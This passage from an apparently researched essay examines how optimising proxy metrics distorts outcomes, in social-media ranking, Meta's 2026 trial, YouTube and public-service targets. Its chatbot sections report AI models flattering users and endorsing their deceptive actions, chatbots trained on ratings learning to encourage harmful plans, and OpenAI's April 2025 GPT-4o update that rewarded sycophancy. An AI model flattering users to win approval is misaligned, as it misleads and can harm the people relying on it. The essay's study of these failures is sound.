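Suppose 1,000 people join a platform, and in the first few weeks its algorithm leads each person to follow five political activists. The activists' posts move everyone's opinions by three points on some scale. A year later, researchers switch half of these people to a chronological feed. The people who were switched still follow the activists and see their posts, so both halves stay at three points. The researchers find no difference between the halves, although the algorithm caused the whole shift. To detect the shift, they would have to compare these people with others who had never had the algorithm.

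Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this pattern on X. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), while those who switched it off kept following much the same accounts as before. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts that people would have seen on the chronological feed was nine percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. That estimate comes from a small group who ran the researchers' browser extension, so its size is uncertain. Opinions can also last regardless of which accounts people follow, since a person who has been persuaded of something doesn't forget it when the feed changes.

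Differences between the people in the two tests could explain the asymmetry. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for differences like these, but they couldn't rule out others, such as a stronger desire for control. Lack of data can't easily explain the asymmetry, because about three times as many people took part in the switch-off test.

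The same reasoning may explain why the chronological feed had no effect on political attitudes in the Meta experiment. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, removing it for a few months might have changed little. But nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on at Facebook, so this remains a conjecture. It also gives little reason to doubt Meta's null result on polarisation in particular, because switching the algorithm on at X didn't affect polarisation either.

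Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid part of the problem, because participants lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Such experiments can't isolate the algorithm's effect, though, because people also lose everything else the platform offers.

### Turning hostility up and down

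Reordering certain posts in a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four.

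After three days of ordinary use, the browser extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group. In the other it added hostile posts, and people saw 23 per cent more. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Ratings ended 2.1 points higher with fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points lower with more. Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so most of them probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

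In surveys placed in the feed, people also reported feeling about five points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points angrier when they saw more. A survey the day after the experiment ended did not detect either change. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary from the publisher of *Science*, that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

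This is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' null result on polarisation. They compared the two feeds that X offered, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of the most hostile posts. A feed can change how people feel about their opponents even if switching X's algorithm on or off doesn't.

It is less clear whether the platform loses engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent or on like and repost rates. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covered the version in *Science*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw.

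#### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced some political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties. The fourth showed posts that went against political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

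Averaged over the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which the researchers compare to the usual rise in America over two and a half years. They found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or empathy with opponents. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (−0.038 SD), mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The ranking that added news was also one of the two that clearly reduced polarisation, so a change that reduces polarisation can make a feed less pleasant to use.

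The effect on polarisation is small and uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had ten main outcomes. Even if none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been about 40 per cent. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Changing every feed might have a larger effect, because the extension could only change feeds on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

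Time on the platform fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time on the platform, no alternative could have increased it. At least on X, then, what the algorithm promotes differs from what people spend their time on, and a platform may be able to reduce hostility without people using it less.

### Feeds ranked by values people choose

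All five of those rankings reflected what researchers thought would be good for society. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead let users decide how to rank posts, using Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 5 for caring and 4 for reputation gets 5 − 2 = 3 points and appears above a post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for everything else.

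The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their X feed side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value important to them. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the second, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one.

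The controls worked, but users who set several at once found it hard to see the effects. A person who can't tell whether a control has worked can't easily correct a mistake, and would have to trust the company or the language model to apply their choices.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the order of the value-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06), and conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation close to zero with X's order. It shows that the feeds differed, but not that the value-ranked ones served people better. Nobody in these experiments used a value-ranked feed for weeks, and the researchers didn't measure whether it made anyone more satisfied or better off.

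Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, told Stanford that ranking a feed by people's own values wouldn't solve every problem and could do little more than echo their tastes. Milli and colleagues had the same worry about stated preferences. Letting users choose the values while the platform also favours posts that appeal across political lines might reduce that risk, but someone would have to test it.

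### Chatbots that flatter or befriend

A feed can only choose among posts people have written, whereas a chatbot can write whatever will please its user. In the simulations described earlier, chatbots learned to encourage harmful plans when simulated users rewarded them for it. Experiments have since tested how real people respond to flattery.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not.

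People who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore reward it for making people less willing to settle their quarrels. The experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. A single conversation also does not show that anyone came to depend on the chatbot.

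*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) is a longer study of dependence and wellbeing. It followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more, rather than heavier use making them lonely.

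*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,532 people, run at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A moderately relationship-seeking chatbot was the most appealing and produced the most attachment.

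After a month of regular use, people still showed signs of wanting the chatbot, and those with a relationship-seeking version saw it more as a friend than a tool. But the researchers found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. This finding is weaker than evidence of harm, but it is a problem for developers who treat attachment as a proxy for wellbeing, because the chatbot could increase attachment without improving wellbeing.

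## Company records and court evidence

Experiments on live feeds can measure how a ranking affects people, but internal memos and sworn testimony are more likely to reveal why a company chose it or which alternatives it rejected. These sources describe changes to products that billions of people use and show what managers were willing to give up to protect a metric.

This evidence is also highly selected. Whistleblowers copy the memos that alarm them, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side. In August 2026 Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified about a 2023 presentation on teenagers' safety. The Jerusalem Post reported that he acknowledged to a lawyer for several US states that one slide no longer included a particular figure. The figure put teenagers' exposure to bullying, hate, nudity and violent content at 1.5 times that of adults. When a lawyer for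 Meta, which owns Instagram, asked about it, Fogu said the figure was on a different slide. Someone who heard only his first answer would think the team had hidden the number from Instagram's leaders.

Outsiders can rarely compare the people affected by the change with a control group either. An employee who writes that a new ranking made politics nastier may be right, but politics might have become nastier anyway.

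### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. Facebook cited research suggesting that talking to people online is better for wellbeing than passively reading or watching. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

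Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before leaving the company. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used them in a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. They reported a second motive for the change, which was that staff wanted to reverse a 2017 decline in comments and other interactions.

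Facebook turned "meaningful" into points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a political attack with 20 likes, 10 angry faces and 5 significant comments would score 20 + 50 + 150 = 220. A bitter argument scored as much as a friendly conversation of the same length.

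#### How publishers and parties adapted

Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn about 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or each other, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were doing badly. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

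An internal Facebook report from 2019 recorded what political parties in Europe had told the company's researchers about its new algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent because of the algorithm. Parties in several countries worried about the long-term effect on democracy.

A party that spends its time attacking opponents has gone beyond gaming the indicator and changed how it does politics. This is the second harm Campbell described, damage to the activity as well as to the indicator. But the 80 per cent figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct, and a party would find it easier to blame an algorithm than to admit it chose to attack. Peretti also had a commercial interest in a different formula.

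#### What staff found and what Facebook changed

Facebook's own data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*, in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), reported that staff had found the same of posts that attracted angry faces. The company changed the formula in stages:

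- In 2018 it cut the weight of an angry face from five likes to four.
- In spring 2020 it removed a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics.
- In September 2020 it cut the weight of an angry face to zero.
- In August 2021 it said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is some of the best evidence in the documents, because staff measured the effect of one specific change. The weight had therefore exposed users to more harmful content without detectably increasing engagement.

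An employee's notes from a 2020 meeting record that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the removal of the reshare boost to other topics if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI". By then the company was protecting MSI, a proxy it had introduced two years earlier as a way to improve wellbeing.

Facebook replied that its integrity teams looked for ways people exploited the ranking and tried to reduce them. A spokeswoman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. The experiments during the 2020 election give her point some support, since they found no detectable effect of a chronological feed on polarisation. They don't contradict the parties' account, though, because they randomised what users saw and didn't change politicians' incentives.

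### YouTube's repeated repairs

YouTube has changed its main proxy at least twice. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, gave the company's account of the changes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021).

YouTube's recommendation system relied heavily on clicks in its early years, and some creators used misleading titles and thumbnails to get them. Mark Bergen's history of the company, *Like, Comment, Subscribe* (2022), describes the "reply girls", women who posted short responses to popular videos, using thumbnails that showed their cleavage. YouTube's software treated the responses as related videos and placed them next to the originals, where people clicked on them and soon left, often annoyed.

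In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time instead of views. Someone who abandons a misleading video after ten seconds adds one click but only ten seconds of watch time, so tricking people into clicking no longer helped a video rank higher. Goodrow wrote that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company accepted the drop because it no longer believed views were a good measure.

Creators then had a reason to make longer videos. Animators, who may need weeks to produce a few minutes of film, complained that the change made their work harder to find, while people who recorded themselves playing video games could easily fill half an hour. Advertising rules were another cause of longer videos. For years YouTube let creators place adverts in the middle of a video only if it ran for at least ten minutes, which would have encouraged padding however videos were ranked.

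Watch time also includes hours that people regret. YouTube therefore started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime." Most viewers never answer, so YouTube uses a model to predict their ratings and checks the predictions against survey answers it held back from training.

Suppose people watch one video for an average of 20 minutes and 40 per cent of them would rate it highly, while they watch another for an average of 12 minutes and 90 per cent would rate it highly. The first has more watch time, but the second has more valued watch time, with 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 minutes compared with 20 × 0.4 = 8 minutes.

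There is much less public evidence about how creators have responded to the surveys. A creator can check watch time within hours and adjust the next video, but can't easily see the predicted ratings, which makes them harder to target. The ratings also have a weakness, because a viewer whose interest in conspiracy theories came from the feed may give conspiracy videos five stars. YouTube evidently doesn't consider satisfaction enough, since it separately demotes some misleading videos.

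Better data on suppliers come from a food-sharing platform that also changed its ranking twice. *The Algorithm Doesn't Recommend — It Orchestrates Strategy*, a newsletter post by strategyliteracy, summarises a 2026 study of the platform by Zhang and colleagues with more than 1.7 million observations. When the platform began to promote highly rated dishes, sellers focused on a smaller core menu and introduced fewer new dishes, because a new dish had no ratings. When it switched to personal recommendations, sellers added dishes to suit different tastes and specialised less.

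The first change helped little-known sellers and slightly weakened the biggest ones, while the second increased inequality between sellers. Since the changes happened one after the other, other events could have contributed. But sellers reversed direction when the ranking did, which would be unlikely if they were ignoring it.

### What platforms report about other signals

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what platforms had disclosed in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which came out of a workshop with people from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. Adding other signals, such as measures of quality or surveys about individual posts, can bring even more of them back. Approval from a varied set of users also indicates quality.

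The same review found that ranking changes can reduce reports of bad experiences such as harassment, but rarely change broad measures like wellbeing enough for a typical company experiment to detect. Few people use controls over their own feeds. The platforms chose which results to make public, so failures are probably under-represented.

Facebook's analytics team reported in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022) that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of the app at first. Over a longer period, use rose above its original level and people were more satisfied. A manager who judged the test after a few weeks would have cancelled a change that was good for both the company and its users.

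Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would consider bad. People saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

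### Core metrics in the 2026 Meta trial

The clearest testimony about this kind of trade-off came in August 2026 from a federal court in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were suing Meta over harm to young users. It concerned "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that suggests a pause after a set period of use.

In a December 2021 blog post, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's wellbeing team the following April, measured how many had set it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that fewer than 0.165 per cent of teenage users switched the feature on and then took the break. Both figures can be true because Mosseri's covers only the teenagers who had set the reminder.

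Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, who could then switch it off, but the team didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified. Fortune (2026) describes these metrics as Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. MLex (2026) reported that the team had already narrowed its request to new users aged 13 because it thought a default for all teenagers was unrealistic. Volichenko described "a lot of fear" of large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors.

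Volichenko also testified that a manager had said the wellbeing team existed partly to protect the company from coming lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, called the feature "designed to fail". He also complained that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13 (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, Meta protected the numbers it tracked while neglecting underage use, which it didn't measure.

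Michigan Public (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers denied the accusations and argued that the company had recognised the risks of overuse and tried to address them. Mosseri said he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. He confirmed that Meta had never told parents or the public how few teenagers used it, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. Meta turned the reminder on by default for teenage accounts in late 2024, after the states sued.

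The testimony is good evidence that concern for core metrics blocked a safety feature, but weaker evidence of what the feature would have done. Volichenko reported a fear of large declines, not a measured decline, and a teenager can dismiss a reminder in a second. Low take-up is also ambiguous, because most people leave most settings alone whether or not they would like the result of changing them. If turning reminders on by default had caused a large fall in use, that would have suggested that many teenagers were willing to stop when prompted, yet it would have counted as a failure on the core metrics.

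### Allegations, verdicts and orders

In their 2023 lawsuit, the states alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to drive compulsive use, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. Before the trial, Meta asked the court to dismiss most of these claims. The judge granted part of the request and denied the rest, in an order that FindLaw reproduces. At that stage a judge considers whether the law would offer a remedy if the allegations were true, so the order isn't evidence that they are true.

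Juries in two other courts did reach verdicts in March 2026, as Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes. In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its platforms. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed one young user, and awarded $6 million in total.

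In August, a separate order in the New Mexico case required Meta to pay $567 million to abate a "public nuisance", in addition to the damages (Digital Journal, *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mn to abate 'public nuisance'*, 2026).

The Oakland trial began on 18 August, and the two sides settled on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the verdict would only have guided Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was to decide the case herself.

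#### How much Meta agreed to pay

Reports of the settlement give different totals. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts it at up to $17 billion over ten years, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives a more precise $17.1 billion. Meta (2026) says about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. Information Age's *Meta settles social media addiction trial for $25bn* (2026) gives the same $18 billion in Australian dollars.

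About $12.7 billion of Meta's $18 billion settlement is unconditional. Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that similar limits on those platforms would also reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage from being the only major platform with them.

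#### What Meta agreed to change

The judge approved the deal, and Meta denied any wrongdoing. Its main terms for users under 18 include:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6am
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- the option of a feed that recommendation systems don't personalise
- hidden counts of likes and reactions.

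The daily limit caps one of Meta's core metrics. It doesn't change what the ranking is designed to achieve during the two hours, unless a teenager or parent chooses the other feed. Béjar compared the limit to letting people smoke as much as they like for two hours a day, and said it "doesn't make the cigarettes any safer". The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, welcomed the limits but wanted outsiders to examine the underlying systems, including those used to determine who is a child.

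An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement. Benjamin (2026), in *Meta commits to make platforms less harmful, but questions remain over implementation*, points out that the auditor's powers and access were still unclear when the parties announced it. The settlement also creates new targets. For example, Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It could do so with quick replies that solve nothing, and an auditor who only timed the replies would miss this.

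### Do the verdicts prove harm by design?

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has criticised Meta for years but thinks people should be alarmed by the verdicts. A provision of American law called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over design features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations. Masnick argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that had all the same features but showed only videos of paint drying. In his view, this means that the harm comes from the content and that the design can't be treated separately from it.

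The thought experiment shows that the features do nothing without content people want to see, but they may still have an effect when that content is there. To find out, someone would have to give similar people the same posts with and without autoplay, and compare how long they watched and how they felt afterwards. Even if the features do matter, Masnick's legal worry could still be justified, because a rule that allows lawsuits over ranking decisions would also apply to small forums and search engines.

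The verdicts also have limits as evidence. The Los Angeles jury considered one woman's life, and nobody can observe how that life would have gone without Instagram and YouTube. Jurors must decide anyway, on a legal standard of proof, and their verdict doesn't estimate how many other users the design harmed. The New Mexico verdict largely concerned predators, so it provides little evidence about whether optimising for time on the app harms people.

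Experts and executives also disputed the science. According to PBS, Mosseri testified in Los Angeles that he didn't believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. In Oakland, Meta's lawyers asked the states' expert whether research establishes that social media causes mental health problems in young people. The settlement left that question open. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

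### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update is unusual because the company itself described the faulty signal, and did so within days. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas and encouraging people to act on their anger or doubts.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with a GPT-4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also used fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed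 that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small calculation shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the old reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours honesty. The new signal gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the new signal makes up a fifth of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5, even though the old reward is still in place.

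#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial couldn't have caught the sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that had caused it.

Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* reported that users in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version each day, so both ratings and return visits favoured release.

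OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. The episode confirms part of what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, that training a model on people's ratings can teach it to flatter them. OpenAI didn't report whether the model singled out susceptible people. The update also included several changes, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

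#### What has changed since

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch even when metrics looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. On releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. It acknowledged that reducing flattery can reduce user satisfaction. That month it also said it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, rather than by time spent, and introduced break reminders during long sessions.

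When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, some users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back. Some described it as a friend. This was the version OpenAI had considered acceptable, from before the April update. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

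## Targets in schools, hospitals, welfare and markets

Outsiders can rarely check how a company's metrics affected its users. Public services leave better evidence, because governments keep records on thousands of schools, hospitals and households, and often apply a target in one place or year but not another. Researchers can seldom assign targets at random, so they use other methods to detect adaptation.

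One way to detect manipulation is to look for bunching at a threshold. If families qualify for a benefit with a score of 47 or less, and nobody is tampering with the scores, there should be about as many families just below the cutoff as just above it. A pile-up at or just below 47 and a gap just above it suggest that someone is changing scores so that families qualify. Bunching doesn't always mean cheating, since a pupil who needs 50 marks may study until they can get 50.

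Researchers can also use an audit measure, a second measure of the same thing, which nobody benefits from raising. If scores rise by ten points on a test that decides a school's future and by three on a test with no consequences, much of the ten-point gain is probably specific to the first test.

The other common method compares places or dates. Suppose waiting times fall by ten days in a region with a target and by four days in a similar region without one. The estimated effect of the target is a six-day reduction, assuming that waiting times would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

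### Test scores in Chicago and Texas

From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading on the multiple-choice Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The city could close schools that didn't improve, and it began to hold back low-scoring pupils in some grades. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers.

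They combined two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then grew unusually little or fell the next, as they would if the pupils hadn't learned the material. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. Either can happen innocently, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. If they had been unrelated everywhere, 0.25 per cent of class results (5 per cent of 5 per cent) would have been in the top 5 per cent on both. The actual share was about 1.3 per cent.

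Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating. Across a range of cut-offs, they estimated that it occurred in about 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year. The true rate is probably higher, since their method missed more than 40 per cent of cases when they tested it by altering six answers for half of a class.

In 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the spring exam. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous year.

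| Classes | Gain on the spring exam | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the suspected classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept all of theirs. The retest separated gaming from real change, which the spring scores alone couldn't do.

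Cheating also increased with the stakes, rising after the new policies in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones. For a class one standard deviation below average, each policy added roughly half a percentage point to a base rate of 1.1 per cent on any one test. The city hadn't yet shut and restaffed any elementary school on probation.

Test scores can be inflated without anyone breaking the rules. Texas used its state test to decide who could graduate and to judge teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared results on that test with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13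 to 0.15 on the NAEP. The reading gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils also narrowed on the state test but not on the NAEP.

Texas wrote new questions every year but kept the format and content very similar, so teachers could drill pupils for the test. Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-graders' maths scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, more than in the country as a whole. Klein and colleagues couldn't say how much of this rise the state's targets had caused. The state and national tests also covered somewhat different material, so their results might have differed a little even without drilling.

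Jacob later made a similar comparison in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* and found considerable score inflation in several states. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes that high stakes are the cause. He re-examined often-cited data from the 1980s and found that artificial gains were, if anything, associated with the absence of high stakes. That may be true of those data, but in Chicago cheating increased when the stakes rose. Security also mattered there, since teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat.

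### Waiting times and ambulances in England

From 2001 the English health department published a star rating for each hospital trust, and later for other health organisations such as ambulance services. Managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

A target set in 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. Inspectors then looked at the individual response times. The number of responses should fall gradually as the minutes pass, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it. The inspectors found evidence that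 a third of services had "corrected" their times.

Services also had some control over which calls counted towards the target. The share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Critics alleged that some services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which would have changed the service itself, improving it for people in towns and making it worse for everyone else.

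Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured performance. Some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a separate limit on how long patients waited for a bed.

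Patient surveys worked as an audit measure here. In 2002–03 most hospitals reported dealing with at least 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure 77 per cent. Patients' memories aren't exact, but their answers suggest that the improvement was real and that hospitals exaggerated it.

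Researchers could compare waits for planned operations across the UK, where only England had star ratings. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* describes the UK's four health services as very similar apart from how governments ran them. By March 2003 almost nobody on the list in England had officially waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

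English hospitals reported their own waiting-list figures, and some manipulated them. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

Carol Propper and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), which used policy differences within the UK. They found that England's targets reduced waiting times without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health at discharge. The health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, also had no doubt that the approach had worked.

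Serious harm to some patients may not show up in an average. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many practices to stop taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.

### Surgeons who choose their patients

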